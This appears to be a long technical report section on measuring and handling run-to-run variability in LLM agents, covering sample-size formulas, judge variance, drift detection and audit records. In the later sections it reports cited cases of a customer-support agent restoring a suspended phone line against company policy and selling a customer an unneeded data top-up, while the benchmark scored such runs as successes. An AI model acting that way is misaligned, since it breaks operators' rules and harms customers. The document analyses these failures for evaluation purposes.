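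The main score averages six components. Five are ratings by a model judge, and the sixth is the share of points that pass formal checks such as running the program's tests. On a scale of 0 to 100, this score had a mean of 67.28 and a standard deviation of only 0.94 across the five runs. The formal checks show far more variation at individual points:

| Runs that passed, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
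|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test points | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Results varied between runs on half of the benchmark's points (16 of 32), although Podivilov and colleagues describe the variation as concentrated in "a small set of unstable points".

The counts give a pass@1 of 72.5% and a pass^2 of 59.7%. The within-task part of the variance is therefore 0.128 out of a total of 0.199, or 64%. On average, there is about a 26% chance that two runs disagree on whether a point passes. This average describes none of the points well, because the disagreement is zero at 16 of them and averages about 51% at the other 16. Of the 32 points, 31 passed in at least one run, but only 15 passed in all five.

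The main score looks steady because it is averaged twice, first over the points and then over six components. If the points vary independently, the share that pass should have a standard deviation of about six percentage points between runs. That share is only one of the six components, so it moves the main score by about one point. A developer who saw only 67.28 ± 0.94 could easily conclude that the assistant behaves almost the same way every time.

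The list of stable points is uncertain because it is based on only five runs. A point with a true 90% pass rate would pass all five runs 59% of the time, so some of the 15 could fail in a sixth run. The experiment also covers only one assistant, one model and Java tasks. Developers can still use the table to decide where to look first, which they couldn't do with a single average.

### Measuring before and after the checks

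With deterministic checks in place, one can also choose whether to compare what the agent proposes or what the system accepts. Suppose the evidence requirement rejects three of the 25 invoice proposals for misquoting the file: the fifth run on invoice 2, which recommended pay, and both query recommendations for invoice 3. The acceptance rate is then 22/25, or 88%. The table gives three versions of the pairwise disagreement on the recommendation.

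| Invoice | All proposals, before the check | Accepted results only | All runs, with refusal as an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

A developer could accurately report that the check halved disagreement among accepted results, or that it increased disagreement by a third when refusals count as outcomes. Neither figure shows that the check removed every correct recommendation for invoice 3. The share of runs that ended with a correct accepted recommendation fell from 48% to 36%.

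A useful report gives four measures for each task: the variation among proposals, the acceptance rate, the variation among accepted results, and the variation across all runs, including refusals. The first measures the agent before the check and helps a developer decide whether to change the model or the prompt. The third measures the variation that remains in the results passed to later steps. The fourth also covers people whose run ended without a result. All the measures of variation should use the same process-relevant properties to define "different".

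*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* keeps failed and incomplete runs in the denominator of its success rates, and Mustahsan and colleagues count timeouts as wrong answers. Leaving such runs out would overstate the success rate of an agent that breaks down on hard tasks. However, grouping refusals with wrong answers hides a difference that matters for the invoice agent, because a missing recommendation causes a delay while a wrong one may cause a payment.

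A task with fewer than two accepted results has no pair to compare, so the third measure excludes it. A report of this measure should state how many tasks were excluded, because a strict check could remove the difficult cases and make the remaining results look stable. It should also state the averaging method. Averaging the five invoices equally gives 12% disagreement among accepted results, but pooling all their pairs gives 6 out of 39, or 15%, because invoices with more accepted runs then carry more weight.

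If the software retries after a rejection, the log should keep every proposal and verdict. The first proposals show how the agent varies on its own, while the final results also include the effect of the error messages. Without the first proposals, a developer can't tell whether a change in the final results came from the agent or from the error messages.

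## How many runs to make and how to find the source of variation

Ten runs of an agent can agree by luck, so a developer needs to know how many runs are needed to support a claim. When runs disagree, the developer also needs to find out why. The developer needs a written plan for both before the first run.

### What to fix in advance

Runs are repeats only if the task, the starting state, the model version and the checks stay the same. For the invoice agent, the starting state includes the documents in each file, the list of assigned invoices and any notes the agent has saved. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that analyse biological data, starts each run in a clean workspace and labels the run with the versions of the model, the scaffold and the benchmark. Without such labels, nobody can tell later which runs are repeats.

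The plan should also name the properties that matter to the process and the number of runs. If a developer keeps adding runs until a difference looks significant, chance will produce "significant" differences far more often than the usual 5%.

### Estimating a rate

Suppose the invoice agent recommends payment in about 90% of runs on one invoice, and the developer wants to know the rate to within 5 percentage points. For 95% confidence, the number of runs is

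n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected rate and m is the margin of error. With p = 0.9 and m = 0.05, n is about 138. A margin of 10 points takes only 35 runs, while a margin of 2 points takes 864. The calculation needs a guess at p, which can come from a small pilot. Without one, p = 0.5 is the safe choice, and gives 384 runs for a margin of 5 points.

This formula is fine for planning, but the matching interval is poor for small samples. If 9 of 10 runs succeed, it gives a range from 71% to 109%. The Wilson interval avoids such results:

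[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate and z is 1.96. For 9 successes in 10 runs, the interval is 60% to 98%, so 10 runs are too few to distinguish a mediocre agent from an excellent one.

### Comparing two versions

To compare two versions of an agent, a developer can run each one several times on the same benchmark and compare the average scores. The number of passes through the benchmark that each version needs is

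n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the score between passes and Δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated n for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations among their coding agents:

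| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine passes per version. Each pass covers 500 tasks, so comparing two versions requires 9,000 agent runs. The formula treats σ as known. If the developer has to estimate it from the same passes, a t-test needs about ten passes per version.

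A standard deviation of 1.5 points is not a constant of nature, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so developers need to estimate their own. It depends heavily on the number of tasks:

σ = √[(pass@1 − pass^2) / number of tasks]

With 50 tasks of the same kind instead of 500, σ would be about 4.7 points and each version would need 89 passes. The total number of agent runs would hardly change.

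This formula also gives a better estimate of σ than the spread of a few total scores. Wang simulated 100 questions with five answers each, each answer with a 50% chance of being right. Estimates from the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the results for each question. The advantage is smaller when most questions are very easy or very hard, but the formula needs no extra runs.

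Comparing the versions task by task also helps, because both face the same easy and hard tasks. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. Without pairing, and with one answer per problem, two such models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the results and averaging over repeated answers together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

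Results for each task also show when one task determines the overall result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks after a single run. Its lead on one of those tasks was 0.300.

### When no violations occur

If an agent commits no violations in n independent runs, its violation rate could still be above zero. The highest rate compatible with the result at one-sided 95% confidence is

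u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

because an agent with exactly this rate would have a 5% chance of n clean runs. For the 60 runs in which Moutesidis's canary recorded no contact, u is 4.9%. A quick approximation is 3/n.

| Clean runs | Violation rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The developer needs 299 runs without a violation to bring the bound below 1%. If one violation occurs, the same claim requires 473 runs in total. Testing alone therefore takes many runs to show that a rare and serious action almost never happens. A scope check that blocks the action gives a stronger guarantee if every action goes through it.

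### When runs are not independent

All these formulas assume that the result of one run doesn't help predict another. Several common practices break this assumption.

Running the same tasks repeatedly is one of them. Suppose a developer runs 28 invoices five times each to estimate the success rate on invoices in general. That makes 140 runs, but the five runs on an easy invoice will mostly succeed together. The effective number of independent runs is

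total runs / [1 + (T − 1) × ICC]

where T is the number of runs per task and ICC is the intraclass correlation, or the between-task share of the variance. With an ICC of 0.6, the 140 runs are worth about 41, and the margin of error at a 90% rate is 9 points instead of 5.

An agent with memory can carry one early mistake into every later run, so sixty runs may reflect a single decision. Clearing the memory before each run keeps the runs independent. If the memory is part of the product, the developer should instead repeat the whole sequence of runs, starting from an empty memory each time, and count each sequence as one result.

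Runs that start within a few minutes of each other have the same server load, model version and outages, so they can agree closely and still differ from next week's runs.

Pooling runs from different configurations gives a bound on their average rate, which may not match the rate of any one configuration. Only 20 of the 60 canary runs used both the verifier and its acceptance rules. Zero contacts in those 20 runs are compatible with a contact rate of up to 13.9%.

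### The same tasks or new ones

An interval is wider if it describes other tasks like the tested ones than if it describes only the tested tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues measured 44.2% accuracy for GPT-5 with web search on the hardest GAIA questions, using 64 runs on each of 26 questions, or 1,664 answers. Based on their variance figures, the rate for those 26 questions is accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points. Their interval for new questions of the same kind runs from 28.1% to 60.4%, and more runs on the same 26 questions would barely narrow it.

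They also give a simpler formula that treats all runs as independent. Here it would give a margin of 2.4 points, which would be correct only if 1,664 different questions had each been run once.

If B is the variance between tasks and W the variance between runs of a task, the average over n tasks with T runs each has a variance of

B/n + W/(nT)

If the total number of runs is fixed, using as many tasks as possible is therefore the best way to predict performance on new tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, if B is five times W, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) similarly finds that, with reworded versions of coding tasks, one run per version gives the most precise average.

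One run per task can't show how much an agent varies between runs, so a study of residual variability needs at least two runs per task, preferably more. Repeated runs are also more valuable when comparing models. Giving two models the same questions cancels out much of the difference in difficulty, and Wang found that most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation among a model's answers to the same question.

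### Holding one source fixed at a time

To find the source of variation, a developer can repeat one part of the system while everything before it stays the same.

| What the developer repeats | What can still vary |
|---|---|
| The checks, on stored proposals | Nothing, unless the recorded state has changed |
| The model judge, on stored outputs | The judge's verdicts |
| One model output, from a recorded history | The model's choice in that context |
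| Whole runs on a deterministic local server, with a fixed seed and live tools | Tool results, timing and memory |
| Whole runs on different days | All of the above, and the provider's service |

The cheapest tests come first in the table and need no new agent runs.

Replaying recorded tool results through a whole run is harder because the model may make a call that isn't in the recording, and then there is no result to return. A frozen copy of the files and databases solves this for internal tools, but there may be no such copy of a live website or another company's service.

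With a fixed seed, a deterministic server removes variation from both rounding and sampling. Each seed leads to only one path, and the live tools might not affect it, so the developer should repeat the test with several seeds. Comparing runs with the same seed on an ordinary server shows how much rounding contributes. These tests require an open model, and the results may not carry over to a hosted one.

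Interleaving the runs of two agent versions keeps a change at the provider from being mistaken for a difference between them. To test one judge, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) interleaved five passes and logged which model version answered each request. The same version answered all 2,250 requests, so an update could not explain the changed verdicts.

### Changing several sources together

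Holding one source fixed at a time can give a misleading answer when sources interact. A factorial design tests every combination instead. Suppose the invoice agent's runs disagree on the recommendation at these rates:

| | Live tools | Replayed tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model calls | 30% | 24% |
| Deterministic model calls | 12% | 0% |

In the ordinary system, replaying the tool results removes 6 of the 30 points of disagreement, and making the model deterministic instead removes 18. Together, these reductions leave 6 points unexplained. The bottom row accounts for them, because replaying the tool results removes 12 points once the model is deterministic. The model's own variation had hidden some of the tool results' effect. The zero in the last cell also checks the experiment, since any disagreement there would mean that another source of variation remains.

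*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger factorial design. Its agents had to find and operate specialised scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. The team varied the information in the prompt, the use of reasoning, the instructions to verify answers, the time limit and the size of the agent's Qwen3.5 model. They ran all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs.

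On three of the tasks, differences between runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores, counting only runs that clearly beat a trivial answer. Counting all completed runs on those tasks, the share was about 61%. Neither figure includes runs that reached the time limit without an answer. Both figures depend on which configurations were chosen, because the share would have been larger if the configurations had been more similar.

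The information in the prompt had the largest effect on scores. In the redshift task, every completed run matched the reference score when the prompt gave a full recipe. More time improved the results when the prompt explained how to load and call the specialised model, but worsened them when it didn't. An experiment that varied only the time limit could have found either effect, depending on the prompt.

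### Splitting the variance into components

A variance-components model describes each result as an overall average plus separate contributions from the task, the day, the run and the judge. When results are simply right or wrong, a developer can estimate the size of each contribution from disagreement rates. Half the rate at which two results differ equals the variance of everything that the two do not share. Suppose a model judge scores the invoice agent's work, and the agent succeeds 72% of the time:

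| Two results that share | Differ | Half of that | Component found by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice, day and run, judged twice | 2% | 0.01 | Judge: 0.01 |
| The invoice and day | 14% | 0.07 | Run: 0.06 |
| The invoice | 16% | 0.08 | Day: 0.01 |
| Nothing | 40% | 0.20 | Invoice: 0.12 |

The ICC is the invoice component divided by the total, or 0.12/0.20 = 0.60. Most of the variation within an invoice comes from the agent's runs, so a more consistent judge would reduce it only slightly.

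The components also show what another design would achieve. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot for this purpose, covering the factors that vary in real use. Each component is divided by the number of separate invoices, days, runs or judgments that the average covers. Here are three ways to spend 200 runs, with the standard error of the success rate in percentage points:

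| Design | For the same invoices | For new invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 40 invoices, five runs each on one day | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 40 invoices, one run each on five days | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 200 invoices, one run each | 2.0 | 3.2 |

These figures assume that good and bad days differ from one invoice to another. If a server problem affects all invoices on the same day, testing more invoices that day doesn't help, and only testing on more days does.

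Mustahsan and colleagues measured ICCs from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, and from 0.50 to 0.74 on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with web search had the highest accuracy (77%) and the lowest ICC.

ICC estimates from few runs can be too high. On the hardest GAIA questions, the ICC for GPT-4o fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex ones. Much of the fall probably comes from their formula, which estimates the variance between tasks from the spread of the task averages. That spread also includes run-to-run noise equal to W/T, the variance between runs divided by the number of runs per task. Wiedmann and colleagues subtract this noise, which should make estimates from five runs less misleading.

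### How much a model judge varies

Language model judges also add variation, and an average score can hide it. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeatedly judge the same pairs of answers to 500 difficult prompts, choosing the better answer or calling a tie, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. Between repeats, the overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. In the first two repeats, 56 changes favoured one of the models being compared and 49 favoured the other, so their effects on the score nearly cancelled out.

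The changes were concentrated in close cases. When the judge had called a tie in a separate run, 43% of outcomes changed on a repeat, compared with about 5% when it had strongly preferred one answer.

Other judges are steadier. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, all through Google's cloud service. On a similar set of prompts, the rate of changed verdicts was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These percentages are not directly comparable with Yorke's because the scoring differs, and newer judges may behave differently. The same models took the top places in all ten repeats when Gemini was the judge, but with the Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between repeats.

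Ayyagari recommends at least five repeats of a judge. More may be necessary if individual verdicts matter. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 votes on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 votes.

A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be a poor judge. When Yorke's judge had to return a verdict without any reasoning, only 5.6% of outcomes changed between repeats, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Switching judges can also shift scores in ways that repeating the first judge doesn't reveal. For a typical design, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in its benchmark scores to differences between judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that testing more items doesn't remove a judge's preference for a particular system, so reducing the effect of that preference requires more judges.

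To decide whether to repeat the agent or the judge, a developer can first repeat each a few times and compare how much variance each adds. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three responses from each model and had a panel of judges grade each response three times. New responses added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as new gradings, so collecting more responses was more useful than grading the same ones again.

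### Detecting drift

An agent's behaviour can also change because a provider updates the model or its servers, sometimes without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The method sends a model the single letter "x", requests one token, and records the log probabilities the service reports for the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares their averages from two periods. It then randomly reassigns the requests to the two periods many times to estimate how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large.

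The team monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They found 2.2 likely changes per model per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. Hourly monitoring of one model would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter return the necessary probabilities. The method also can't show whether a change came from the model, the software or the hardware, or whether it matters for a particular task.

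To see whether a change matters, the developer has to rerun the agent on a fixed set of tasks. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures drift as the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions. But some outcomes will differ even if nothing has changed. Yorke's method for comparing judges corrects for this:

excess = disagreement between versions − average disagreement within each version

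If the old and new versions disagree on 20% of invoices, and repeated runs of each version disagree with one another on 12%, the excess disagreement between versions is 8 percentage points.

A single failure after an update is weak evidence that the update made the agent worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the provider may have changed its infrastructure without notice. But a model with a constant 90% success rate would also pass and then fail in 9% of pairs of runs. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore defines a regression as a statistically significant decline in quality.

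For the invoice agent, the developer could choose 100 test invoices and run the agent on them repeatedly to establish a baseline, say a pass@1 of 90% and a pass^2 of 84%. The agent would then handle each test invoice once a week. By the formula for σ, the weekly score has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If fewer than 85 runs succeed, the developer runs the whole set again. If fewer than 85 succeed the second time, the developer investigates before the agent handles more real invoices.

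With an unchanged agent, the score would fall below 85 in about one week in 80, and two weeks in a row far less often. In the first week, the rule would catch a fall to 80% about 93% of the time, but a fall to 87% only about 2% of the time. Averaging scores over several weeks makes small declines easier to detect. The developer should also track the share of each recommendation and the acceptance rate, because the agent could switch from one wrong recommendation to another without changing its success rate.

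### What to report

Mustahsan and colleagues propose an evaluation card that lists the benchmark, the agent's settings, the number of runs, the scoring method and known limitations. For an agent with deterministic checks, a report of residual variability should contain:

- the tasks, how the developer chose them, and the starting state, including any memory
- the versions of the model, scaffold, tools and checks, together with the provider, the decoding settings and the dates of the runs
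- the process-relevant properties, and whether the developer fixed them before the first run
- the number of tasks and of runs per task, and the treatment of retries, timeouts and incomplete runs
- for each task, the variation among proposals, the acceptance rate, the variation among accepted results, and the variation across all runs including refusals
- pass@1 and pass^2, with intervals that state whether they apply to the same tasks or to new ones
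- for each type of violation, the number observed, the number of independent runs and the upper bound on the rate
- the version of any model judge or verifier, and how often its verdict changed on unchanged outputs
- the sources of variation that the developer held fixed, and how much disagreement remained each time
- the rule for detecting drift, and the changes that would require new measurements

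## Whether the remaining variation should be removed

Once a developer has measured how much an agent's accepted results vary, someone has to decide whether to remove that variation. People who ask for a reliable agent may want the same output every time, a correct output, an output within set limits, or a decision that someone can explain afterwards. An agent can meet any of these demands and fail another.

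### Four different demands

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested agents on financial tasks for IBM. One task was to approve, reject or modify 50 proposed trades. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, decided each trade the same way in every run, but only 20% of its decisions were right. It chose "modify" for 82% of the trades, whatever they contained.

An agent can also break the rules and still reach the correct outcome. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) analysed recorded runs of an agent that handles phone customers' problems. In one run, the agent looked up a suspended line and received a record showing that the contract had ended. It restored the line anyway, against company policy, and later transferred the customer to a human. The benchmark gave the run full marks because it tested only for the transfer.

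In another of these runs, the agent stayed within the limits but got the result wrong. It read twice that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer plenty was left, and then sold them an extra gigabyte for $2. The purchase was below the permitted maximum, and the agent had checked both the usage and the price, so it broke none of the rules Huang counted.

An explainable decision may not be repeatable. If the invoice agent's software keeps the file, the quoted line and the results of the checks, an auditor can trace how a "pay" recommendation reached the accounts department, although another run might have recommended "query". A decision can also be repeatable without being explainable, as when a model always returns "reject" and cites nothing.

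### The case for repeatability

Khatchadourian imagines an examiner who asks a bank to show that its system would flag the same transaction again. The paper cites the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, the EU's AI Act and a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST. Khatchadourian interprets all three as placing consistency above small gains in accuracy that nobody can explain or reproduce. This is an interpretation because the paper quotes no passage that requires a rerun to give the same answer. Khatchadourian also sets pass marks for the paper, such as 95% agreement on decisions about alerts that need escalation.

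Its test harness runs an agent several times on each case. The first run stands in for the decision under audit, and the harness compares every run with it on the order of the tools, the tools together with their arguments, and the final decision. The main tables use a strict version of this measure, which counts a case as repeatable only if all its runs match.

The harness also defines faithfulness, the share of claims in the agent's explanation that match the evidence it retrieved. A claim matches if the words it shares with a piece of evidence make up at least 60% of the distinct words in the two combined, and the key names and numbers agree. This fixed rule avoids the variation that a model judge would add, and it agreed with human annotators on 89 of 100 samples. But it can miss a paraphrase, and it can't distinguish "the rate rise caused inflation" from "inflation caused the rate rise".

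The January 2026 version of the paper covered 74 configurations of 12 models at temperature zero and reported a correlation of 0.45 between determinism and faithfulness. The conference abstract for *Replayable Financial Agents* gives the same figure. The March version withdraws this result because it came from reconstructed data and simulated averages. It keeps the 74 configurations only as a baseline without tools and adds 4,705 agent runs with seven models. These runs measure determinism and accuracy but not faithfulness, so the paper no longer has a valid result on how determinism relates to the use of evidence.

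The table gives the percentage of cases with the same decision in every run, then the percentage of right decisions, for the six models that used tools. The last row, which is not from the paper, shows what an ordinary program would score by always giving the most common right answer, which is "dismiss" for the alerts, "approve" for the trades and "fix automatically" for the data errors.

| Model | Alerts: same / right | Trades: same / right | Data errors: same / right |
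|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 / 38 | 100 / 20 | 94 / 42 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86 / 35 | 62 / 34 | 84 / 43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68 / 52 | 96 / 63 | 94 / 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 / 40 | 50 / 57 | no result |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82 / 33 | 86 / 67 | 84 / 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72 / 69 | 78 / 40 | 64 / 24 |
| One fixed answer | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 60 |

On the data errors, the fixed answer beats every model on both measures. It would still be useless in practice, because it would dismiss all 15 alerts that needed escalation.

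Across 21 combinations of model and task, the correlation between determinism and accuracy was −0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.31. The data are compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction or with none. Two of the 21 points are based on only two cases each. Khatchadourian concludes that developers have to measure both properties, which is sensible whatever the true correlation is.

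The strict measure also makes the hosted models look more repeatable than the local ones, because they ran three times on each case while the local models ran eight times. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs only 43%. Qwen's lead in repeatability is therefore probably understated, and gpt-oss-20b looks worse beside the hosted models than it should. In the baseline without tools, the group of small models that includes gpt-oss-20b made the same decision in every run of each case, so a test without tools can badly overstate an agent's stability. All of these models now have successors.

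Repeated runs can estimate a varying agent's success rate with a known margin of error, so Khatchadourian goes too far in arguing that accuracy figures aren't trustworthy until a model is highly deterministic. But the bank can't promise that a varying agent would make a particular decision the same way again. Khatchadourian suggests starting with a repeatable small model and fine-tuning it for accuracy, but doesn't test whether the model stays repeatable afterwards.

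### The case for keeping variation

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that a single deterministic output hides both what a model can do and how it fails, because a model defines probabilities for many outputs. They propose two other goals: that the frequencies of different outputs stay the same across repeated tests, and that the output's meaning or the task's outcome stays the same even if the wording changes.

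In the first experiment, 17 models answered questions from four older language tests, along with reworded versions that should have the same answers. The measure was accuracy on the reworded questions divided by accuracy on the originals. For GPT-4o, this ratio was 0.75 to 0.84 with one greedy answer, and 0.87 to 0.93 with the majority of ten sampled answers.

A second experiment asked models to recognise sentiment and sarcasm in reviews and online comments. For most models, the majority answer from 16 samples was 8 to 22 percentage points more accurate than one greedy answer. In a third experiment, models summarised news articles under instructions about length, content and style. Llama 3 met all the requirements 48% of the time with one greedy answer, and 64% of the time when software picked the best of eight samples.

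These experiments compare one answer with a choice among many, so they don't isolate the effect of randomness. A majority vote also makes the final answer less variable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model samples the right one 60% of the time:

| Method | Right answer | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 60% | 52% |
| Majority of 9 samples | 73% | 61% |
| Majority of 101 samples | 98% | 96% |

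The vote improves accuracy here by making the answer more consistent. If the model sampled the right answer only 40% of the time, voting would make its answers just as consistent but almost always wrong. The first two experiments support using random samples to reach an answer, but they don't show any benefit from letting the final answer differ between runs.

Another problem with the summary experiment is that the software picked the best sample using the same scores that defined success. One of those scores compared content with a human-written reference summary, which a deployed system would not have. The size of the gains is also uncertain, because the text reports 10 to 13 points for the best models, while the table shows 16 for Llama 3 and 19 for Mixtral-8×22B. The caption of a graph of accuracy against the number of samples contains the word "Placeholder".

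The argument about hidden failures doesn't depend on these figures. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a harmful output, one greedy run will probably miss it, but several hundred independent samples will probably include it. Greedy decoding could plausibly hide competence too, since one of the models tested by Bjarnason and colleagues failed many coding tasks at temperature zero that it could otherwise solve.

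None of this rules out repeatable deployment. Joshi and colleagues consider deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and regression testing, and object only to making them the norm. A developer could test the invoice agent with hundreds of seeds and differently worded invoices, then deploy it with one fixed seed on a deterministic server. Over many invoices, the success rate should be about the same as in the tests, as long as the developer didn't choose the seed based on its results. Setting the temperature to zero instead would change the odds of each action, so the developer would need to evaluate that version separately.

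With a fixed seed, an error on a given invoice recurs on every rerun, which helps a developer find the cause. It also helps an attacker because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, an exploit works reliably once someone has found it.

Repeatability also applies only to identical inputs. Two suppliers might charge for the same unapproved hours in different words, and a deterministic agent could pay one and query the other every time. This is a realistic concern, because GPT-4o's greedy answers were 16% to 25% less accurate on the reworded questions than on the originals. Checking that similar cases receive similar treatment therefore requires testing reworded cases as well as reruns.

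### A record of each accepted result

Mandl and colleagues take a third position, in which variation may remain inside the deterministic envelope if a check limits its effects and someone can trace every accepted result. For each accepted run, their design stores a record with four main parts:

R = (s⁻, τ, g, s⁺)

Here s⁻ is the accepted state the run started from, τ is the trajectory, g is the set of check results, and s⁺ is the newly accepted state. The record also includes the conditions for acceptance, the prompt, the model version, the decoding settings, and the agent's tools and permissions.

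For the invoice agent, s⁻ would include the file as it stood at the start of the run, and s⁺ the accepted recommendation. If an auditor asks months later why the company paid for six extra hours, the record shows that the agent read the buyer's thank-you email and quoted a genuine line from it, that the recommendation passed both checks, and that no condition required written approval. The auditor has then found a gap in the conditions that regenerating the recommendation would not have revealed.

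People use "replay" for several operations on such a record:

| Operation | New model call? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Read the stored outputs back in order | No | What happened in the original run |
| Rerun the checks on the stored proposal and state | No | Whether the code gives the same verdict |
| Generate a new output from the stored input | Yes | What the agent would do now |

As with R-LAM's replays, reading the recorded outputs back doesn't test whether the agent is repeatable. Rerunning the checks is a real test, because a different verdict means someone has changed the rules, the record or the checking code. A newly generated output may differ from the original record without making that record wrong. Khatchadourian's harness generates new outputs, despite the word "replayable" in the paper's title.

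An examiner needs the first two operations to learn why the bank flagged a transaction, and the third to learn whether the bank would flag it again. If the provider has withdrawn the model, only the first two are possible.

A record can't fully explain why the model chose one action over another. Khatchadourian cites OpenAI research showing that a model's written reasoning can be misleading about the computation behind its output. The auditor should therefore rely on the recorded evidence and check results, and treat the agent's stated reasons as claims to verify.

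### Why an unflagged run may not comply

If variation is acceptable whenever the results pass the checks, what the checks cover matters a great deal. Huang examined 456 released runs from a phone-support benchmark, four on each of 114 tasks. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. Huang added failure-detection methods one at a time and counted the runs that at least one method had flagged.

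| Method added | What it looks for | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own score | A wrong end result | 231 |
| Rule checker | A breach of any of 19 policy rules | 391 |
| Support check | A claimed repair or a data purchase without a reading to justify it | 401 |
| Early-warning model | Resemblance to runs that failed | 407 |

The remaining 49 runs appear to have no failures, but Huang states that this is "not a compliance claim". Each method detects only its own kind of failure, and each flagged runs that all the others missed. The support check flagged 117 runs, 71 of which the benchmark had scored as successes.

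The count of 49 also depends on which rules Huang included. The company's policy has a twentieth rule, which forbids combining ordinary text and a tool call in one message. Huang excludes it from the totals because he considers it a formatting rule. The agent broke it in 452 of the 456 runs, so at least 45 of the 49 unflagged runs broke a written rule.

To keep such limits visible, Huang proposes a ledger that marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. Each entry applies to one version of the system and states what kind of evidence would be enough. The rule against restoring a line after its contract ends applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30, so the rule is not established for the agent as tested. A check before each action would have refused all 30 restorations. The rule is therefore established for a version with that check, provided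 that every call goes through it and the software keeps the contract record. Huang did not rerun the agent to see what it would do after a refusal.

A good success rate can't stand in for this evidence. The benchmark scored 22 of the 30 forbidden restorations as successes, and an early-warning model trained on its scores detected none of the 30. Huang expresses the problem as a bound:

P(violation) ≤ P(failed outcome) + P(violation in a run scored as a success)

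Testing outcomes more often improves the estimate of the first term only. The second term needs a separate measurement, which for this one rule gave 22 out of 456, or about 5%.

The ledger also has no way to establish repeatability from a single run, because repeatability is a relation between runs.

### Choosing by stakes, reversibility and ease of checking

Adding the stakes to Mandl and colleagues' two criteria, reversibility and ease of checking, helps to decide what to do about variation:

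| Stakes | Reversible? | Easy to check? | Example | What to do about variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Yes | Filling in a draft form | Leave it |
| Low | Yes | No | Summarising an email thread for a colleague | Leave it and review a sample |
| High | Yes | Yes | Changing the payment program before release | Leave it, check the result strictly and keep a record |
| High | Yes | No | Placing a temporary hold on a customer's account | Compare several runs and send disagreements to a person |
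| High | No | Yes | Paying an invoice that matches its purchase order | Let code decide |
| High | No | No | Paying for the six disputed hours | Have a person decide from the evidence |

Low-stakes actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a routine acknowledgement, need a check beforehand, but small differences in wording can usually stay.

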